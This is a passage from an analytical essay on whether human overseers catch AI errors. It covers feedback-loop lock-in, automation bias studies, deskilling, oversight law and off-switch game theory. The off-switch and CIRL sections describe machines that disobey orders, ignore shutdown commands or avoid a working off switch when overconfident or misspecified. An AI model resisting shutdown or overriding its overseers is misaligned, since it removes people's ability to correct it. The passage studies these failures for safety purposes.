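The users in the equations get evidence from outside the loop by taking a fresh measurement at every step, but their inflated confidence soon outweighs it. Real users have outside evidence too, and unlike the users in the equations, they can notice that their own observations keep contradicting the chatbot and give it less weight. They can also look up a fact that settles the question. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do abilities that a chatbot acquires without human data. How these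 forces balance against the loop is still an open question.

Another objection is that each user may count for less as the number of users grows. People tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and training might do the same. Without that adjustment, trust values slightly over 0.001 would cross the threshold with a million users, which makes lock-in look almost inevitable. If training instead gives each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the left side of the threshold formula becomes 100 × 1/100 × λ₂, or λ₂. Confidence then grows out of control only if users trust the chatbot's belief more than its stated confidence warrants. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot, so the theorem describes a way lock-in could happen, but we can't use it to tell whether lock-in is happening.

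Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that varies between users and changes slowly over time, as long as the combined value stays above the threshold by some fixed margin. If users became a little more sceptical, the error would therefore remain fixed unless their scepticism took the whole group below the threshold.

### Simulated users and real conversations

To simulate the process in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The model also played an authority that based its view on the group's. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their opinions. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

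Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, which included population decline and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In the Ginsburg debate, opinions began in two groups, with an average of about 0.5, and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The instructions made this result much more likely. They told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, asked for an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, and forbade them to call the issue complex. The authority had to pick one of the existing beliefs, and the simulated people never received new evidence. Since the topics were matters of opinion, the simulation couldn't show people converging on a false belief.

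The study of real conversations is more informative. It used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models, held over about a year through a third-party website. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad groups higher up. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

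Their main measure of diversity takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest group in the tree that contains both. It then averages, over all pairs, the size of the tree divided by the size of that group. The formula is

diversity = 1 − log(average ratio) / log(size of tree).

For example, suppose the tree contains a million concepts. If every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both concepts, the ratio is 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair falls within a group of 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5.

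Diversity on moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some increases may come from people discovering more uses for the chatbot.

They also looked for sudden changes when the website switched to a newer version of a model, since developers may have trained the new version on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. The other measures mostly agreed for two switches. For the third, they were mostly inconclusive, and one pointed upwards. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested a lasting loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

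A change that coincides with an update may not come from the feedback loop, because a new version can differ in many ways besides having learned from recent users. If it writes better code or refuses more political questions, people may bring it a narrower range of requests without changing their beliefs. News events or a change in who uses the website could have the same effect, and with only three version switches, a single coincidence could greatly affect the result. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

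A loss of diversity is also an imperfect sign of error. If everyone who believed that distance from the sun causes the seasons learned that the Earth's tilt causes them, people's views on the subject would become less diverse and more accurate.

### How people take over a model's bias

Experiments give stronger evidence that models influence people, which is one half of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

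A neural network trained on their answers labeled 65% of the sets "more sad". It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it labeled every set "more sad" because the more common label was the only pattern it could learn.

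Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. Beforehand, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This averaged 56.3% over 300 rounds with the network and reached 61.4% in the last block. They gave their own answer in each round before seeing the network's, so they weren't copying it but had learned to see the faces more as it classified them. When they could then change their answer, they did so in about a third of disagreements.

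People who saw other people's answers switched in only 11% of disagreements, and their own bias didn't grow. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, people still picked up some of the bias, but less than when the answers were labeled as the network's.

The same kind of learning can improve human judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced people as much as the accurate one did, but they reported that it had influenced them less.

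Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they showed only one turn of the loop, and they don't know how long the acquired bias lasts. People judging faces in half a second also have little time to reason or look things up. Later evidence extends the concern to conversation. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. In that study, flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. If developers train on that preference, users will be rewarding the answers that distorted their judgement.

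### Annotators who ask a chatbot

People hired for their judgement sometimes use a language model instead. For the 2023 paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that detects synthetic text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

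More recent estimates vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed about 50 people on each of two platforms about privacy and drones. They found signs of AI use among more than 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk but fewer than 10% on Prolific, a platform known for better data. They could not confirm which answers came from a chatbot.

The most direct evidence so far comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of the 712,930 tasks they had submitted since December 2022. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that rate hadn't risen in more than three years.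 Just 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

Participants used ChatGPT for opinions as readily as for facts. In 55% of the affected submissions, it supplied an attitude, preference or other personal response. About half included ratings, choices or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the affected submissions. The instructions had clearly banned AI in 60 of the submissions with a payment decision, and researchers paid for all 60.

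The 1% figure doesn't count any use of other chatbots, which most of these workers also had. It also comes from research studies, not from the people AI companies pay to write demonstrations and explain their ratings. Those people may be more tempted to use chatbots, because their work often requires long written answers. There is little evidence about them. Futurism reports, from internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., that contractors training Google's AI through Scale AI in 2023 and 2024 submitted spam that included "GPT-generated thought processes". The report gives no rate.

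The rate matters because the limit on bias that Taori and Hashimoto proved depends on the share of new labels that people supply. Suppose a company relies on people for 20 of every 100 new labels. If a chatbot writes 1% of those 20 without the company's knowledge, the limit barely changes. If it writes 40%, people supply only 12 labels and the limit rises by two-thirds, though the company's records still show 20.

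### What makes a human judgement independent

A judgement can count as independent evidence only if the person forms it before seeing the model's answer. A company can hide that answer until the rater has committed to one, which avoids the direct effect of automation bias. But the experiment with faces shows that this isn't enough, because people answered first and still absorbed the network's bias from earlier rounds. A reviewer who has spent six months reading a model's work is likewise influenced by it on every new question, even when the model's answer is hidden.

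The person therefore also needs evidence that didn't come from the model. Even a rater who has used a chatbot for years can correct it by checking an astronomical table. But a rater who relies on an article that a chatbot wrote can't correct it, even if they have never used a chatbot themselves, and they may not realize that they can't.

Finally, raters need varied views and sources, or their agreement means little. If five raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five learned the answer from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right only 70% of the time.

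## Whether human overseers catch machine errors

A rater can have independent evidence that an answer is wrong and still let it through, so the last premise of the case for preservation is that people catch errors in practice. Researchers have tested something close to this premise many times by showing people a machine's answer and letting them overrule it.

### Better than the best of either alone

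*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

People often do better with AI than without it, but that doesn't show that they catch its errors, since someone who copied every answer from a good model would improve too. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone. If the AI does better alone than with a reviewer, the reviewer is making the answers worse.

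Hedges' g puts different tasks on one scale by dividing each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
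| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The benchmark is slightly strict because the higher of two measured averages is often inflated by chance. But this would lower the results in both of the last two rows, and one of them is clearly positive.

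Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the same split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. People working alone told fake hotel reviews from real ones 55% of the time, an AI did so 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's verdict scored 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help from an AI that was also 73% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

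Some arithmetic shows why reviewing a better model is harder. Suppose a model is right a share p of the time. A reviewer corrects a share h of its wrong answers but also spoils a share f of its right ones. Accuracy after the review is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h,

so the review helps only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). For a model that is right 73% of the time, the reviewer has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the figure is 99. A reviewer who catches half of that model's errors still does harm if she spoils more than about one correct answer in 200.

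Results varied widely around these averages. Human-AI combinations performed worse on tasks that involved choosing between options (g = −0.27) but not on tasks that involved creating something, where the estimate was 0.19 with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. Approving or rejecting a model's output is closer to choosing than to creating. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

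Those experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found similar results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed.

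This update relies on the kind of review it studies, because AI agents did its searching, screening and data extraction. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. If one paper in 20 contained an error, a sample of 30 would include none of those papers about 21% of the time. A checking agent from a different model family found no wrong figures in another 30 papers, though Vaccaro and colleagues accept that different models may make similar mistakes.

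### When people find out whether they were right

Most participants in the earlier experiments had little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported those experiments. A typical participant answered about 30 questions in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

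The table shows how the combinations compared with the better of the two alone.

| Condition | Number of results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimate the overall difference associated with feedback at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. They calculate that the data raise the odds that feedback matters by a factor of 2.4, which is weak evidence. Among studies with explanations, the difference is 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and the odds rise by a factor of 21. They found no sign that feedback helped in studies without explanations.

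This pattern makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and a person who never learns the outcome can't find out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. In three studies with data on each question, Berger and colleagues also found that people learned to follow the AI when it performed better, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

No study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to learn. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues added each of the original analysis's other factors to their calculation in turn, but factors that nobody recorded could still explain the results, and 24 results are very few. Their May preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*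 (2026), claimed that explanations help only when people can learn to verify the AI's reliability. The published version replaced "only" with "mainly" and added that the results are correlational.

Raters in AI training often work under the condition that produced the worst results. A chatbot's answer usually comes with reasons, and the company mostly can't tell raters whether their judgements were right because it doesn't know either.

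### Judges who know that the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. A reviewer at an AI company is likely to believe the same of the model they review.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first guess, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

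People were right 55% of the time before their conversation with the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly. On average, the probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when the model was wrong, so they had some ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

Each person in the study faced one question that the model had got wrong, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, or 38%. Their overall score of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, so they were about 2.1 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Because the model was right three times in four, they would have needed a ratio of 3 to match its accuracy.

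Even the 38% slightly overstates how well they did. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, they found 20 in which the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the model told them. Most of the rest involved luck or misreading. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or hides its errors well.

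Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not statistically significant. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The chance of a £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

The second study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each judged 48 answers from a GPT-4 model over several weeks. They could look things up online but couldn't use other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions worth researching, written by the same model. Each person spent about 20 minutes per answer, which adds up to some 1,700 hours for the whole group.

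The model was right 75% of the time, people with the list 73%, and people without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Research that makes a reviewer more confident in a wrong answer can be worse than no research, because the reviewer is then less likely to ask for a second opinion.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging. People who talked to a model did better than both the model and unassisted people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They think that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, which happens less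 often as models improve.

The participants were non-specialists answering questions chosen to be hard for them, and both models date from 2023. A specialist in evidence law would presumably have caught more of the errors on that subject. A newer model would make fewer errors, but that would raise the required ratio.

The *Bias in the Loop* experiment is closer to everyday training work because its 2,784 participants checked labels. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite it in the second International AI Safety Report. Besides the effect of having to supply corrections, the experiment found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic background did. Sceptics noticed more errors, while people who liked automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The experiment didn't assign these attitudes, so it can't show that making a rater more sceptical would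 help. It does suggest that a company could unintentionally weaken its own checks by recruiting enthusiasts as reviewers.

### Experts doing their own work

Doctors who interpret medical images differ from these participants in two ways. They know the subject, and they can see the evidence for themselves.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view, and their accuracy improved overall. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert had been right alone and then adopted a wrong AI estimate, and found a rate of about 7%. They cite earlier studies in other branches of medicine with rates of 6% to 11%.

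Some of these reversals would probably have happened without the AI, since people don't always judge the same image the same way two weeks later. Time pressure made the errors resulting from these reversals larger but didn't make the reversals more frequent. Experts who had more professional experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less.

Relying on advice isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers measure it with the *weight of advice*,

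(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has moved halfway towards the AI's suggestion, which is a weight of 0.5. That is the right amount if the two are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, but general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way. In their own study, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. A wrong suggestion would therefore have moved the experts a long way, even though they weren't blindly deferring to the AI.

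Other studies found much larger effects. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misclassified most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

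The wider literature also doesn't settle how much expertise protects people. Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies disagree on whether experts show automation bias at all, even when the AI plays a similar role. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In the 2026 update, people from online crowdwork platforms gained less from AI than others did, but that analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

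Expertise seems to weaken automation bias without removing it. The benefit probably depends on experts examining the evidence themselves, as pathologists do when they look at the tissue, rather than reading only a model's summary of an image.

### How people lose the ability to correct

Experts may get worse at catching machine errors if automation takes over the practice that built their expertise. Bainbridge predicted this for industrial operators in 1983, and two recent studies measured parts of it.

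In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They measured the share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

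That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The loss of skill is inferred from the measured fall in detection. The study did not randomly assign centres to adopt the AI, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. The doctors performed many more examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, and could have been more tired or hurried. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period, so either the loss of skill also affected assisted work or something else had changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or whether the doctors would recover with practice.

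*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, provides better evidence of causation because it assigned people at random. Fifty-two programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The people who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. They had finished slightly sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). The people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may be why they understood errors better. This is the third sense of learning from human mistakes described in the first section, in which the person learns.

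How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their scores. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored well, while those who had it write or repair the code scored badly. But participants chose their own approach, so the difference may arise because more able or curious people asked for explanations.

Shen and Tamkin measured skills that people failed to learn in about an hour, not the loss of skills they already had. They tested people immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. It is reasonable to worry that someone who learns to program with AI will miss more errors in a model's code five years later, but the experiment can't show that either.

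The further claim, that AI companies will lose the human judgement they need to correct their models, is an inference from studies like these. Rating answers may not reduce skill in the same way as leaving a search for adenomas to software, because the rater still has to judge. Working with an accurate system can even improve people's judgement, as Glickman and Sharot found with the moving dots. The risk looks greater when AI takes over the work that gives reviewers their knowledge. Someone who has never debugged a training run will probably find it hard to tell whether an agent has debugged one properly.

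### Rules that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of machine error by requiring a person to supervise. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, for reasons like those in the experiments above.

He also argued that the requirement can do harm by legitimising the flawed systems it is meant to restrain. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm, for example to decide who gets bail or benefits, can point to the official who signs off each decision. The algorithm then looks safe enough to adopt, although the official rarely catches its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official.

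Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that bad design creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, when it also has problems of its own.

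Green's claim that people fail at oversight is easier to test than his claim about legitimacy, which concerns how officials and the public react. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives review the plan. He doesn't conclude that agencies should drop human oversight.

These policies may have reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list several, such as treating the people affected with dignity, giving them somebody to hold accountable, and slowing a process down. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear the case, even one no more accurate than the software. But the argument for preservation in AI training depends on people finding errors, so these other reasons don't support it.

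The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known rule. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
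- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

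Article 14 requires systems to make human oversight possible, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could meet much of the requirement with good documentation, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. Such a warning may not be enough, because the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew that the model was sometimes wrong and still missed errors. A company can also measure how many errors its overseers catch, and a regulator could reasonably ask for those figures as evidence that oversight is effective.

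The rule doesn't apply yet. It would have covered most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed it. The National Law Review reported that the new date for high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety rules.

Article 14 also has little to do with the raters and engineers who supervise training, because it concerns systems in use. Article 15 is more relevant because it requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs.

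### How far the evidence applies to people who supervise training

Hardly anyone has measured how many errors people catch while supervising the training of a large model. The known setup errors at OpenAI and Anthropic can't be used to estimate a rate, because they include only the errors that somebody found. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, which shows that noticing an error doesn't help if the person who notices it can't stop the release.

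The laboratory results probably apply best to routine rating and label checking. Both involve a long series of short judgements on a machine's suggestions, with little feedback and often no evidence beyond the suggestion itself. Ordinary working conditions may be worse than those in a short experiment, since raters have months in which to get bored. But a company may have better raters than an online experiment can recruit, and more opportunity to train them.

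Medicine is a poor comparison for someone judging a 400-page research log written by an agent. A pathologist can look at the tissue and form an opinion in a minute or two, but checking the log independently might mean repeating the research. The comparison is better for specialists who check work in their own field, such as a mathematician reading a proof.

Training also combines many judgements, which can reduce or increase the share of errors missed. Suppose three reviewers each catch 38% of a model's errors, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study, and their mistakes are independent. If the company rechecks every answer that any reviewer rejects, it will catch 76% of the errors. But if each reviewer also rejects 18% of the correct answers, the company will have to recheck 45% of those too. A majority vote would catch only 32% of the errors, fewer than one reviewer would alone, because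 each reviewer misses more errors than they catch.

Whether a human and a machine together beat the better of the two alone is also not quite the right benchmark for training, because errors can pass from one model to the next. In the simple model of a training loop, errors that the automatic check couldn't detect grew by 0.1 percentage points per round. Suppose a company adds a reviewer who removes 10% of these errors in each round but adds 0.2 points by making correct answers wrong. After three rounds, the undetected error rate is about 0.8% with her and 0.3% without her, so she appears to be doing harm. But the rate with her levels off at 3%, while the rate without her overtakes it in the 29th round and keeps rising.

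These figures are invented, and the result depends on her catching errors that the check can't. If she learned about the subject from earlier versions of the same model, she may catch none of them and only add her own.

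## When to accept a fallible correction, and which human checks to keep

If a wrong answer does enough harm, a reviewer can be worth consulting even if they sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones. How much error a company should tolerate in its reviewers depends on the stakes and on how often the system is right without them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine should let a person overrule it. In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or presses the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

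If the person overseeing a robot always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision than by acting, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. It does better by waiting if the action could turn out to be either. But a robot that is certain of its own judgement gains nothing by waiting, and it would calculate that it should override anyone who might make a mistake. So the robot has a reason to accept correction only if it is uncertain about what people want and the person correcting it judges reasonably well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car, whom they wouldn't give an off switch.

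An automatic training process presents a similar choice whenever it can either go ahead with a label or an update, or hold it for a person. Suppose that going ahead is good with probability p, which gains g, and otherwise bad, which loses L. A person misjudges the case with probability e, and a veto is worth zero. Going ahead is then worth pg − (1 − p)L on average, and asking is worth p(1 − e)g − (1 − p)eL. Asking is better if

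(1 − p)(1 − e)L > p × e × g.

The left side is the loss that the person prevents, and the right side is the gain that she blocks by mistake.

| Chance that going ahead is good | Size of loss | Average value of going ahead | Asking beats going ahead if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | g | 0.2g | 40% |
| 90% | g | 0.8g | 10% |
| 90% | 5g | 0.4g | 36% |
| 90% | 10g | −0.1g | 53% |

When the loss equals the gain, the limit on the reviewer's error rate e is 1 − p, so a more accurate system requires a more accurate reviewer. Higher stakes raise the limit again. But in the last row, going ahead is worse than doing nothing, so asking must also be better than doing nothing, which lowers the limit to 47%. In this model, it is never worth asking a person who is wrong more than half the time.

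The stakes can also change whether the reviewers in the last section help. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people overturned wrong answers about 2.1 times as often as right ones. That ratio was too low for them to match the accuracy of the model, which was right three times in four. But if rejecting an answer had only withheld it, and a right answer did an amount of good g while a wrong one did twice as much harm, the same reviewers would have raised the average value of an answer from 0.25g to about 0.31g.

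Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of human error, in which people rarely make mistakes when much depends on the decision. In one version of their formula, a person wrongly allows 27% of actions that would lose 1 point, but less than 1% of actions that would lose 5 points. This may fit a passenger who sees the car heading for a cliff, but it fits AI training less well because a serious fault can be hard to see. For example, OpenAI's testers thought the flattering GPT-4o update felt only slightly off.

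In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

### Obeying while learning

A correction can also help with later cases. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes orders the wrong thing. A robot that estimates her preferences from all her orders can do better than one that obeys each order, because her random mistakes average out. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying. When she makes more mistakes, the robot takes longer to learn what she wants but eventually gains more from disobeying.

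This works only if the robot's model includes what Mina cares about. Suppose the assistant that plans her meals considers price and cooking time but not allergies. Mina usually wants quick, cheap food but keeps rejecting the quick, cheap peanut noodles. The assistant can't represent the reason, so it may treat her rejections as mistakes and serve the noodles.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience.

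They also propose a test for missing features. The robot first obeys a set number of orders, ten in their experiment, and estimates the person's preferences from each order separately. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with an adequate model would nearly always choose to obey the order it had just used for its estimate. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The test wouldn't reveal a consistent human bias that looks like a preference, and the simulated people in the experiment made only random mistakes.

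### When the system's own estimates are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that these results fail when people most need an off switch. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In one of his examples, programmers have a 10% chance of reversing a sign in the machine's reward function. In half of those cases, the machine assigns 54 points to an action that actually loses 50. It ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that shutting down would lose those 54 points.

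This happens in only 5% of runs but loses 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points that the best outcome can earn. If programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can earn 0.9 points on average. Even then, a faulty machine that can avoid situations where the button works has a reason to do so. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

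The reversed sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment was a real error of this kind. If an engineer had been awake, they could have stopped the run, because stopping it didn't depend on the reward code.

Overconfidence causes the same problem in the simple model. Suppose gains and losses are equal, the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and the system is right 60% of the time but estimates that it is right 99% of the time. Asking is actually worth 0.5g and going ahead 0.2g. By the system's estimate, asking is worth 0.89g and going ahead 0.98g, so it never asks. A company therefore shouldn't use a system's confidence alone to decide which of its outputs people review.

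Another difficulty is that the person and the machine usually each know something the other doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a machine of the kind Carey criticises will shut down when it should. One condition is that the machine knows everything the person has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when it doesn't.

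In their example, an assistant offers to run code that deletes files. The person knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Person's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has, so her best choice is to allow the code only if her system is new. The average result is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Asking less often is better here, even though the person reasons perfectly. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, however, she could approve only the matching pairs, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

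So showing reviewers more of the evidence may be better than leaving them out. But Garber and colleagues warn that giving the person only part of the assistant's information can make it optimal for the assistant to ask her less often. Later models cover repeated decisions. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine learns when to act and when to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds the assumption that only the machine has information about how good its proposals are, and only the person knows her preferences.

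### When the person and the system make the same mistakes

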